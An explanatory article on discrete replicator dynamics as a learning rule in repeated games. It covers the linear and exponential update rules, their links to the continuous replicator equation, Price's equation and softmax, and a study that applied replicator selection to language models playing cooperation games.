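# Discrete Replicator Dynamics as a Learning Rule in Repeated Games

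## Repeated play, mixed strategies and the replicator equation

Discrete replicator dynamics is a rule for adjusting behaviour in a game that the same players, or the same population, play repeatedly. After each round, the rule multiplies the probability of each action by a number that increases with the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This shifts probability toward actions with higher payoffs. The idea comes from mathematical biology, where the "player" is a whole population and the multiplication represents natural selection. Economists and computer scientists use the same mathematics for a single decision-maker who learns from experience. Most analysis of the rule starts from the replicator equation, a continuous-time law that the best-known versions of the rule approach when behaviour changes only a little in each round.

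### The stage game

The stage game is the one-round game that players repeat. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A player can choose actions at random using a mixed strategy x, which gives a probability x_i to each action i. A player who always cooperates puts probability 1 on cooperation. The payoff u_i of action i is its expected payoff against what the others currently play. If the other player cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 2y on average, while defecting earns 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y. The average payoff ū weights these payoffs by the player's own mixed strategy.

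Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever y is. This makes cooperation a strictly dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy earns more whatever the others play. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), a survey of the mathematics, also allows the better strategy to be a mixture. Suppose the opponent has two moves. Action A earns 1 against both, B earns 3 against the first and 0 against the second, and C earns 0 against the first and 3 against the second. Neither B nor C always beats A, but a coin flip between them earns 1.5 on average against either move, so the mixture dominates A.

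A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Each then earns 1, although each would earn 2 if both cooperated.

### Learning rules and plans

In this literature, "learning in a repeated game" means only that a player updates a mixed strategy after each round, using a fixed rule that takes the current strategy and that round's payoffs as inputs. The player does not forecast the opponent's behaviour or try to influence it.

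Repeated-game theory more often studies strategies that depend on the history of moves. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It responds to the opponent's move regardless of payoff, and it gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly distinguishes the iterated game, where a move can reward or punish earlier moves, from the evolutionary game, where higher payoffs lead to faster reproduction. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and earn 2 a round, while two players who shift probability towards whichever action has the higher payoff drift to mutual defection and earn 1.

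Treating tit-for-tat as an action in a larger game combines the two ideas. Suppose each "round" is a ten-round match of the prisoner's dilemma, and the two available actions are tit-for-tat and always defecting. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two kinds meet, the defector earns 12 (a 3 followed by nine 1s) and the tit-for-tat player earns 9. In a population where a share x plays tit-for-tat, that strategy earns 9 + 11x on average, against 10 + 2x for defection. Tit-for-tat therefore takes over if x starts above one ninth, and defection takes over if it starts below. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe this pair as bistable for the same reason. The learning rule is still short-sighted, and the reciprocity comes entirely from the available actions.

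### The replicator equation

The replicator equation goes back to Taylor and Jonker (1978), two mathematicians at Queen's University in Ontario, in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price had defined an evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly one that a small group of mutants cannot invade. Their definition concerns a population at rest and doesn't specify how the population moves after a disturbance. Taylor and Jonker wanted to add an account of that movement to the biology of animal conflict.

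Taylor and Jonker started from head counts. Suppose n_i individuals use action i, out of N in total, and suppose that their number grows at the rate r_i. The share using action i is x_i = n_i/N. Differentiating this fraction gives x_i(r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the average growth rate in the population. The remaining step is an assumption about biology: the growth rate of a type equals the payoff it earns in the game. Substituting u_i for r_i gives

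dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū)

The left side is the rate at which the share of action i changes. The bracket on the right compares the payoff of action i with the population average, so an action spreads when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. The factor x_i is there because actions spread by being copied, so an action with few users gains few new ones, however well it does, and an action with no users stays unused. The changes across all actions sum to zero, so the shares still add up to one.

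If a share x of the population cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 1 + x and cooperators earn 2x, so the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x). A population with 90% cooperators takes about 2.2 units of time to fall to 50% and about 6.8 to fall to 1%. Selection lowers the average payoff from 1.9 to about 1 over that time, because each defector gains at the expense of the others.

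If every individual cooperates, however, the share does not change. Universal cooperation is a rest point of the equation but not a Nash equilibrium, and the arrival of one defector upsets it. Hofbauer and Sigmund set out the general relation between rest points and Nash equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. A strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse, attracts all nearby states. A rest point must be a Nash equilibrium if it is stable, or if a path that starts with every action present converges to it. None of these statements holds in reverse, so a game can have a Nash equilibrium that the equation never reaches.

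### A population or a single player

So far x has described a population in which each member always uses one action, and x_i is the share of members using action i. In the individual reading, x_i is the probability that one player chooses action i, and the equation describes how that player's probabilities change. Taylor and Jonker noticed both possibilities and wrote that in their mathematics "we do not distinguish between the two interpretations", but their derivation assumes that individuals keep one pure action for life and pass it on to their offspring.

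The difference is visible if everyone in the population uses the same mixture, say half cooperation and half defection. Then there is only one type, so nobody does better than average and inheritance changes nothing. But a single player with that mixture would move towards defection. The equation applies to an individual if the population consists of the player's competing actions, with the probability of each action as its population share. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) uses the phrase "population of ideas" for this.

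For the population reading, the number of individuals must be very large, so that chance does not matter, and they must meet at random, so that u_i is the average payoff of type i. The types must also breed true or spread by an equivalent form of copying, such as imitation. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the shares obey the replicator equation without any births or deaths if individuals occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen other and switch to an action with a higher payoff with a probability proportional to the gain.

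The individual reading does not need a large population, but it requires the player to know, or at least respond to, the payoff of every action, including those not taken. Members of a single population play against each other, so u_i depends on x itself. With two separate players, each one's payoffs depend on the other's mixed strategy, so the model needs two linked equations, one per player. This difference does not matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff from defection is higher by 1 whatever the opponent does, but in other games it determines the result.

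Maynard Smith and Price used the hawk–dove game to model fights over a resource. Suppose the resource adds 2 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 4. Two hawks fight and average −1 each, two doves share and get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Against an opponent who plays hawk with probability y, hawk earns 1 − 2y more than dove on average. In a single population, the share of hawks settles at one half, because hawks do better than doves below that share and worse above it. This mix is an interior equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which every action has positive probability.

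Suppose two separate players learn, starting with hawk probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The first player's opponent plays hawk slightly less than half the time, so the first player's hawk probability rises. The second player's falls, and they end with the first always playing hawk and the second always playing dove. They follow the one-population path to one half only if they start at exactly the same probability. In the simulations and theory from *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, the one-population equation typically converges to mixed equilibria and the two-population equation only to strict ones.

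The same formula therefore applies under both readings whenever the payoffs are the same. Sorin (2020) makes this explicit in *Replicator Dynamics* with a "unilateral" version, which has one agent, a set of actions, and a stream of payoffs u_i(t) from an unspecified source. The payoffs may come from the agent's own population, from an opponent who is also learning, or from an environment that follows no game. The one-population and two-population equations are special cases.

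### Other routes to the same equation

*A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984) reports that within biology alone, four fields studied equations of this type independently. These were population genetics, ecology, animal behaviour, and the chemistry of self-replicating molecules before life. The equation already existed when Peter Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983. They borrowed Richard Dawkins's word "replicator" for anything that makes copies of itself and comes in variants that differ in how many copies they make.

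The population view of mixed strategies is older still and began in game theory. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, quotes a passage from John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis on a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium. In this interpretation, participants need not understand the whole game and only accumulate experience of what works. Nash did not publish that part of the thesis at the time.

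In economics, Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, linked the replicator equation directly to learning. They applied to games a model of learning by reward that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller had developed in the 1950s. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a player who earns u moves a fraction u of the way towards always playing the action that earned it. The expected change in x_i is a gain of x_i u_i (1 − x_i) from rounds in which the player chooses i, minus a loss of x_i times the sum of x_j u_j over the other actions, from rounds in which the player chooses one of those. The total is x_i(u_i − ū), the right side of the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin proved that the learning process converges to the equation in a continuous-time limit. The player sees only the payoff of the action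 taken, so replicator dynamics can describe learning without knowledge of every payoff, provided that the steps are small and only average behaviour matters.

Computer scientists studied a different problem, online learning, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, such as the forecasts of several experts, and aims to do nearly as well as the best single option, with no assumption about how the payoffs arise. Volodya Vovk proposed an algorithm for this in 1990, and Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, and later Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, developed closely related ones. The algorithm chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated payoff. Under the replicator equation from biology, the logarithm of x_i/x_j changes at the rate u_i − u_j, so each x_i is proportional to its starting value times the exponential of its accumulated payoff.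 As Sorin points out, the algorithm in continuous time is therefore the replicator equation started from equal probabilities.

### Generations and rounds

These results all hold in continuous time, but a repeated game is played in rounds, and many species have separate generations. Taylor and Jonker also gave a discrete version, in which an action's next share is its current share multiplied by one plus its payoff, then divided by the population average of one plus the payoff. Maynard Smith's book *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982) expressed the same idea in terms of fitness. Each individual has a base fitness that the game raises or lowers, and a type's share grows in proportion to its total fitness. Hofbauer and Sigmund also credit that book with a continuous-time variant that divides the payoff by its average. In a single population, this division changes only the speed of the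 dynamics. With two populations, each population's payoffs are divided by its own average, and in some two-action games where solutions of the ordinary equation circle an equilibrium forever, the variant makes the equilibrium stable.

Taylor and Jonker had already found that the discrete version can move away from an equilibrium that the continuous one approaches. They constructed a game with three actions in which equal shares are evolutionarily stable and solutions of the continuous equation spiral in towards them. When the inward pull is weak, the spiral is almost a closed loop, and a population that moves in discrete steps overshoots the curve a little each time. After one circuit, the accumulated errors leave the population farther from the equilibrium than when it started.

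## One round of the update and the role of the reweighting function

Taylor and Jonker's discrete version multiplies each action's share by one plus its payoff. The general discrete replicator rule allows other multipliers. It applies a function f, the reweighting function, to each payoff and updates the probabilities by

new x_i = x_i f(u_i) / Σ_j x_j f(u_j)

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions. Suppose a player has three actions and f(u) = u, so that the multiplier is the payoff itself.

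| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the round | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Probability times payoff | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Probability after the round | 0.294 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 1 |

Dividing each product by the total of 1.7 turns the products back into probabilities. B and C end with equal probability because C started with two thirds of B's probability and earned one and a half times B's payoff.

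The denominator is the average of f(u) over the player's current mixture, so an action gains probability if its own f(u_i) is above that average. With f(u) = u, this happens exactly when the action's payoff is above the average payoff, as in the replicator equation. This need not hold for other functions. With f(u) = u³, the multipliers in the example are 1, 8 and 27, with average 8.3, so B falls from 0.3 to 0.289 even though its payoff of 2 is above the average payoff of 1.7.

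When two players learn, they update at the same time, and each player's payoffs depend on the other's strategy before the update. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) uses this two-player rule with f(u) = u. The players are two genes, and each gene's actions are its variants.

### Positive and increasing

The function f must be positive for every payoff that can occur. Suppose f(u) = u and two actions have probability 0.5 each and earn −1 and 2. The products are −0.5 and 1, their total is 0.5, and the rule returns −1 and 2, which are not valid probabilities. With the same f, an action that earns exactly zero drops to probability zero in one round and stays there. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating against an opponent who is certain to defect earns 0, so one such round would remove cooperation permanently.

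Biologists avoid this by adding a constant C to every payoff. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2018) follows Maynard Smith in calling it background fitness, and requires it to be large enough to keep every multiplier positive. *A Unified Perspective of Evolutionary Game Dynamics Using Generalized Growth Transforms* (2018) includes the same kind of constant for the same reason. The constant also slows learning. With C = 10, the multipliers in the three-action example become 11, 12 and 13, and the probabilities move only from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.470, 0.308, 0.222). The constant would cancel in the replicator equation, which contains only differences between payoffs. Multiplying f by a positive constant has no effect on the discrete rule, because the rescaling removes it.

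The function must also be increasing, so that a higher payoff always means a larger multiplier. Dividing the update for action i by the update for action j removes the common denominator:

new x_i / new x_j = (x_i / x_j) × f(u_i) / f(u_j)

If actions i and j are both in use, the ratio of i's probability to j's grows exactly when u_i is greater than u_j. In the example, C had 0.4 times the probability of A and ends with 1.2 times, since it earned three times as much. This holds for every increasing f, whereas the rule that an action gains probability exactly when it earns more than average does not. Viossat calls dynamics with this property monotonic. The property applies only to single actions, so a mixture of actions that earns more than another action need not gain on it.

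Viossat interprets the payoff as a material gain, such as food, territory or money, which f translates into fitness. Two species playing the same game for the same food could therefore evolve differently. For an individual learner, f describes how strongly the player reacts to payoffs of different sizes. The linear and exponential rules are two choices of f.

### States that the rule leaves unchanged

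An action with probability zero stays at zero, as under the replicator equation. If an action starts with positive probability, its probability remains positive after any finite number of rounds, though it may become extremely small.

A rest point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. An action i with positive probability keeps the same probability only if f(u_i) equals the average of f(u). All actions in use must therefore have the same value of f and, since f is increasing, the same payoff. This is true for any choice of f, so every discrete replicator rule has the same rest points as the replicator equation.

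These rest points therefore include every Nash equilibrium and some states that are not equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no unused action would earn more. Mehta and colleagues point out that rest points need not meet this condition, because the rule does not explore new actions. For example, a player who uses only B and C, which both earn 2 in every round, will never try A, even if A would earn 5. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, all four combinations of pure actions are rest points, but only mutual defection is an equilibrium.

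The extra rest points are unstable, however. If an unused action would earn more than the actions in use, a small probability on it grows each round by a factor of about f(u_i)/f(ū), which is greater than 1. Mehta and colleagues use this argument for the rule with f(u) = u to show that every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. In the one-population prisoner's dilemma under the same rule, when almost everyone cooperates, defectors earn about 3 and cooperators about 2, so the defectors' share grows by a factor of about 1.5 each round. If one individual in a thousand defects at the start, defectors are a majority after 16 rounds.

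A strict Nash equilibrium still attracts nearby states, because the equilibrium action earns the most there and the probability of every other action shrinks relative to it each round. For mixed equilibria, the discrete rule can behave differently from the continuous-time equation, as Taylor and Jonker's spiral showed, and the outcome can depend on f.

### Why the average payoff rises, and when it falls

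If payoffs stay fixed, one round of the rule cannot lower the player's average payoff. The new average is Σ x_i f(u_i) u_i divided by the average of f(u). Subtracting the old average ū gives

new ū − ū = Cov(f(u), u) / (average of f(u))

where Cov is the covariance under the old probabilities, a measure of whether f(u) and u tend to be high together. It equals half the sum, over all pairs of actions, of x_i x_j (f(u_i) − f(u_j))(u_i − u_j). Because f is increasing, the two brackets always have the same sign, so no term is negative. The average therefore rises unless all actions in use earn the same.

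With f(u) = u, the gain in average payoff is the variance of the payoffs divided by their mean. In the three-action example this is 0.61/1.7, or about 0.36, so the average rises from 1.70 to 2.06. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this result from George Price's 1972 equation, as a discrete version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Price's equation also has a mutation term, which can be negative, so even with fixed fitnesses the average can fall if offspring are worse than their parents.

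Games add a term of the same kind, since the payoff of an action can change from one round to the next. The full change in the average is

Cov(f(u), u) / (average of f(u)) + Σ_i (new x_i)(new u_i − u_i)

The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative and larger in magnitude. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with probability one half, and both use f(u) = u. Cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 2, so each player's probability of cooperating falls to one third. This would raise a player's average payoff from 1.5 to 1.67 if the opponent had not changed. But the opponent makes the same change, which lowers the payoff of both actions by a third of a point, so the average falls to 1.33.

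The same happens in a single population. Nashpy's *Discrete Replicator dynamics*, a documentation page for a Python library, uses a version of the hawk–dove game in which two sharers earn 2 each, an aggressor earns 3 from a sharer, who gets 1, and two aggressors earn nothing. The population starts with 95% sharers. In the first round, aggressors earn 2.85 against 1.95 for sharers, and their share rises from 5% to 7.1%. The average payoff then falls from 1.995 to 1.990. The shift towards aggression would have raised it by 0.019 if each strategy's payoff had stayed the same, but both payoffs fell, which lowered it by 0.024. After ten rounds 57% are sharers, and the population approaches an even split, where the average is 1.5.

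Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's success depends on how common each type is. According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, Fisher's theorem does not hold in this case, and the population generally does not move towards a maximum of fitness. So the rule is sure to move a player towards higher payoffs only if the other players' strategies stay fixed.

### The logarithmic form

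Taking logarithms of the equation for the ratio turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(new x_i / new x_j) − ln(x_i / x_j) = ln f(u_i) − ln f(u_j)

In the first example, the ratio of C to A rises from 0.4 to 1.2. Its logarithm rises from −0.916 to 0.182, a change of 1.099, which is ln 3 − ln 1.

These changes add up over rounds. After T rounds, the probability of action i is proportional to

x_i(0) × exp( ln f(u_i(1)) + … + ln f(u_i(T)) )

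where x_i(0) is its starting probability and u_i(t) its payoff in round t. This is the formula for the exponential rule, in which each probability is proportional to the exponential of accumulated payoff, with ln f(u) in place of u. Every discrete replicator rule is therefore the exponential rule applied to transformed payoffs. Viossat credits Antonio Cabrales and Joel Sobel (1992) with first seeing that the logarithm of the multiplier plays this role in discrete time.

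This form allows a direct comparison of different functions f. If f(u) = u, payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 have logarithms of 0, 0.69 and 1.10, so the step from 1 to 2 has a larger effect than the step from 2 to 3. If f(u) = u², all three logarithms double, and one round has the same effect as two rounds with f(u) = u at the same payoffs. The order of the payoffs does not matter, since only the sum of their transformed values enters the formula.

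The transformation applies to each round's expected payoff, averaged over the opponent's possible actions. With f(u) = u, an action that earns 1 or 3 with equal probability against the opponent's current mixture counts as ln 2 = 0.69, the same as an action that always earns 2. Replacing each entry in the payoff table by its logarithm would therefore produce a different learner. But if the opponent alternates between pure actions, so that the action earns 1 in one round and 3 in the next, its total is ln 1 + ln 3 = 1.10, compared with 1.39 for an action that earns 2 in both rounds.

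Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, work with the same logarithms in continuous time. They treat log-odds, the logarithms of ratios between probabilities, as the natural coordinates for the dynamics, because log-odds can take any value, while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. They also build on a reading of the replicator equation as Bayesian inference, which goes back to Cosma Shalizi. The discrete rule has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with the current probability x_i as the prior for hypothesis i, f(u_i) as the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, and the new probability as the posterior.

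The analogy is harder to sustain if the evidence has to be about the opponent's behaviour. Suppose each action stands for a prediction of the opponent's moves, and its payoff against a move is the logarithm of the probability it gave that move, plus a constant that depends only on that move. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating against both moves, so "defect" would have to give both moves a higher probability than "cooperate" does. This is impossible because each prediction's probabilities must add up to one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a strictly or weakly dominant action always rules out this representation.

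They then study a payoff that does have a Bayesian reading in every game, in which the logarithm applies to the opponent's probabilities. If the opponent cooperates with probability y in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating scores 2 ln y and defecting scores 3 ln y + ln(1 − y). Defecting scores less for every y between 0 and 1, so cooperation spreads. Cooperation cannot spread this way in the discrete replicator family, because ln f increases with the expected payoff and so preserves the ranking of actions in each round.

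### Selection among language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used the rule to study how cooperation would change if users gradually moved to the AI models that earn the most. They tested six configurations of large language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, where two sellers gain by undercutting each other's prices.

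The models played each game in its original form and under several mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Under repetition, the same partners meet again and see the last three rounds. Under mediation, players can delegate their move to a third party whose action depends on who else delegates. Under contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on their actions. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in all.

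The results form a larger game in which each action is a choice of model and the payoffs are the average scores from the match-ups. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares for all six models and ran 1,000 updates. Their appendix specifies exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1, which corresponds to f(u) = exp(0.1u). The table shows the average payoff in the population, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

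| Mechanism | Equal shares | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, and only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It earned the least, so selection removed it. The average then fell because the other models could no longer exploit it. With a mechanism, models that cooperated reliably earned more and spread, which raised the payoffs of other cooperators too. Tewolde and colleagues also tested two reputation systems, in which players change partners and see each new partner's record. These reached only 0.321 and 0.227 with equal shares. Tewolde and colleagues could not run selection on them because the constant change of partners left no table of match-ups.

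The logarithmic form shows how strong this selection is. At a learning rate of 0.1, a payoff gap of 0.5 between two models lowers the ratio of the weaker model's share to the stronger's by about 5% per update, so the weaker model practically vanishes over 1,000 updates. A lasting gap of 0.01 reduces the ratio only by a factor of about 2.7 over the same period. In the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, GPT-4o earned 0.47 against the final population, while most other models earned 1.00, a gap of 0.53.

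A model's rank can also change as its competitors disappear. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, was second best in the equal population and second worst at the end.

The models did not learn or adapt during the 1,000 updates, which only changed their shares using a fixed table of scores. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes the calculation as an approximation of a process in which people copy, select or use the more successful agents more often. The rule cannot introduce a seventh model, so the outcome depends on which six were there at the start, and it may also depend on their initial shares. The paper notes that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. A population that starts with too few cooperators could end there, as with tit-for-tat and constant defection.

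## The linear and exponential rules

The linear rule multiplies each share by f(u) = 1 + ηu, and the exponential rule multiplies it by f(u) = exp(ηu). The step size η sets how strongly one round's payoffs move the strategy. Taylor and Jonker's discrete model uses the linear rule with η = 1, and *CoopEval* used the exponential rule with η = 0.1 to select among language models. The linear rule comes from counting births in a population, and the exponential rule from adding up the payoffs each action has earned.

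### Births and background fitness

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, derive the linear rule from head counts. Suppose n_i individuals use action i, a generation lasts a time η, and u_i is the net number of offspring per individual per unit of time. The next generation then has n_i(1 + ηu_i) individuals of type i. The whole population grows by the factor 1 + ηū, so

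new x_i = x_i (1 + ηu_i) / (1 + ηū)

Suppose a population of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors plays the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating earns 1 against this mixture and defecting earns 2. With η = 1, the cooperators grow to 100 and the defectors to 150, so cooperators make up 40% of the next generation. With η = 0.1, they grow to 55 and 60, and the cooperators' share is 47.8%.

Maynard Smith's version, f(u) = C + u, where C is background fitness, is the linear rule with η = 1/C, because C + u = C(1 + u/C) and the rescaling removes the common factor C. If individuals would have ten offspring without the game and the game adds one or two, η is 0.1. A small step size therefore means the game contributes little to reproduction. According to *A Unified Perspective of Evolutionary Game Dynamics Using Generalized Growth Transforms*, computer vision researchers have used the rule with a constant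 baseline payoff to search for the largest fully connected group of nodes in a network.

With C = 0, fitness equals payoff, which gives the proportional rule, f(u) = u. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) defines the discrete replicator dynamic this way, multiplying each share by its fitness and dividing by mean fitness. Because η = 1/C, the proportional rule is also the limit of the linear rule as η grows without bound. In the example, the proportional rule reduces cooperation's share from one half to one third. No linear rule with positive η can reduce it by more in one round at these payoffs, but the exponential rule with η = 10 would reduce it to about 0.00005.

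### Summed payoffs and softmax

The exponential rule starts with a single learner who keeps a score y_i for each action. After each round, the learner adds ηu_i to the score, including the scores of actions not taken, and then chooses action i with probability

x_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

This formula is the softmax function. Only the differences between scores matter: an action that leads another by 1 is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. Adding ηu_i to a score multiplies exp(y_i) by exp(ηu_i), and exp(y_i) is already proportional to the current probability x_i. The new probabilities are therefore

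new x_i = x_i exp(ηu_i) / Σ_j x_j exp(ηu_j)

If the scores accumulate payoffs continuously, as in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026), the softmax gives the replicator equation.

The softmax can also be derived from an optimisation problem. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, describe a class of learners that choose the mixture that maximises total payoff so far minus a penalty. If the penalty is Σ x_i ln x_i, the negative of the mixture's entropy, the solution is the softmax. This penalty is lowest when all actions are equally likely and highest when one action is certain. Without it, the learner would put all its probability on the action with the highest total payoff.

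The same idea describes a single round. The learner picks a new mixture p to maximise

η Σ p_i u_i − Σ p_i ln(p_i / x_i)

where the second sum is the relative entropy between the new mixture and the old one. It is zero if the learner stays put and grows as p moves away from x, so it acts as a cost of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain. This requires ηu_i − ln(p_i/x_i) to be the same number for every action, which means that p_i is proportional to x_i exp(ηu_i).

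With η = 1, the exponential rule maximizes expected payoff minus relative entropy from the current probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both actions start out equally likely, keeping those probabilities gives 1.5. Certain defection has an expected payoff of 2 and a relative entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which gives 1.31. The exponential rule lowers the probability of cooperation to 0.269, where the expected payoff is 1.73 and the relative entropy is 0.11, which gives the maximum of 1.62.

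The linear rule solves the same problem with ln(1 + ηu_i) in place of ηu_i. At η = 1, this shrinks the gap between payoffs of 1 and 2 from 1 to 0.405, so the learner moves less under the same penalty and cooperation falls only to 0.400.

The exponential rule also has a biological reading. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) defines fitness as the exponential of payoff, so that payoff is a growth rate. A type that grows continuously at a fixed rate u for a time η multiplies by exp(ηu). If all births come at the end of the period, it multiplies by 1 + ηu. With η = 1, continuous growth turns 50 cooperators into 136 and 50 defectors into 369, so the cooperators' share is again 0.269.

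### The limit of small steps

Subtracting x_i from both sides of the linear rule gives an exact formula for the change:

new x_i − x_i = [η / (1 + ηū)] × x_i (u_i − ū)

The last factor is the right side of the replicator equation. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, moves the state in its current direction for a short time and then recalculates the direction. The linear rule is therefore an Euler step for the replicator equation, with a length of η/(1 + ηū) instead of η. In the prisoner's dilemma example with η = 1, the average payoff is 1.5, so the step length is 0.4. Cooperation is changing at a rate of −0.25, so it falls by 0.1.

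With background fitness C, the step length is 1/(C + ū). A population with a higher average payoff takes shorter steps, because a given payoff difference is a smaller part of its total fitness. For the proportional rule, the step length is 1/ū. This rule is also an Euler step of length 1 for the replicator equation with its right side divided by ū, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls the Maynard Smith form. Two linear learners with the same η but different average payoffs take steps of different lengths, so together they do not move in quite the direction that the replicator equation specifies.

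Andrade and colleagues get the exponential rule by applying Euler's method to the scores instead of the probabilities. The scores move in a straight line for a time η, and the softmax then converts them to probabilities. These are always valid, whereas moving the probabilities in a straight line can make some of them negative if the step is too long.

To compare the two rules at small η, expand each in powers of η. This uses the approximations 1/(1 + ηū) ≈ 1 − ηū and exp(ηu) ≈ 1 + ηu + η²u²/2. Leaving out terms in η³ and above, the change in x_i is

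linear: η x_i (u_i − ū) − η² x_i ū (u_i − ū)

exponential: η x_i (u_i − ū) + ½ η² x_i [(u_i − ū)² − Var(u)]

where Var(u) is the variance of the payoffs under the current mixture. Dividing by η and letting η shrink to zero leaves x_i (u_i − ū) in both cases, so both rules become the replicator equation. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos carry out this expansion to first order for both rules and for a model of pairwise imitation, which has no second-order term at all.

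The second-order term of the linear rule is the first-order term multiplied by −ηū. It depends on the level of payoffs but changes only the length of the step, which becomes shorter when the average payoff is positive. An action still gains probability exactly when it earns more than average, as in the replicator equation. The second-order term of the exponential rule depends only on payoff differences and can reverse the direction of a small gain. In the earlier three-action example, the middle action earned 2 against an average of 1.7. At η = 1, the linear rule raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.333, while the exponential rule lowers it to 0.292 because the probability of the best action grows so fast that the middle action's share falls.

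In the prisoner's dilemma at η = 0.1, starting with cooperation at one half, the first-order change in cooperation is −0.025 under both rules. The second-order term is 0.00375 under the linear rule. It is zero under the exponential rule because both payoffs are equally far from the average. After one round, cooperation is 0.478 under the linear rule and 0.475 under the exponential rule.

The table shows the one-population prisoner's dilemma run from the same starting point over one unit of time, divided into more and more rounds. The replicator equation gives 0.269 at the end.

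| Step size | Rounds | Cooperation, linear rule | Cooperation, exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.292 | 0.269 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.271 | 0.269 |

The linear rule's error shrinks roughly in proportion to η. The exponential rule has no error here because defection always earns 1 more than cooperation, and when the payoff gap is constant, the exponential rule solves the replicator equation exactly.

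The exponential rule is no longer exact when the payoff gap changes during the step. In the hawk–dove game with 10% hawks, hawks earn 0.8 more than doves, and this gap shrinks as hawks spread. Over one unit of time, the replicator equation raises the share of hawks to 0.186. One exponential step with η = 1 raises it to 0.198, because the rule uses the initial gap of 0.8 for the whole step. One linear step raises it to only 0.136.

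The rules also stay close to the replicator equation only for a limited time. Each round introduces an error of order η², and a fixed period contains a number of rounds proportional to 1/η, so the total error over that period is of order η. But these errors can compound, and the bound that Andrade and colleagues derive for the exponential rule grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

This matters for their main result, that the replicator equation can simulate any computer program if the game's payoffs are chosen suitably. They could extend the result to the exponential rule only for computations with a known limit on the number of steps, because η must be small enough for the whole run. At a large fixed η, the long-run behaviour of the two rules can differ completely, and one can settle down in games where the other becomes chaotic.

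### Adding a constant to the payoffs

Suppose every payoff rises by a constant c. Under the exponential rule, each multiplier gains the same factor exp(ηc), which the rescaling removes, so nothing changes. Under the linear rule,

1 + η(u + c) = (1 + ηc) × (1 + [η/(1 + ηc)] u)

and after rescaling, the result is a linear rule with the smaller step size η/(1 + ηc). Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the exponential result at 0.269 for η = 1, but moves the linear result from 0.400 to 0.480, the same as with the original payoffs and η = 1/11.

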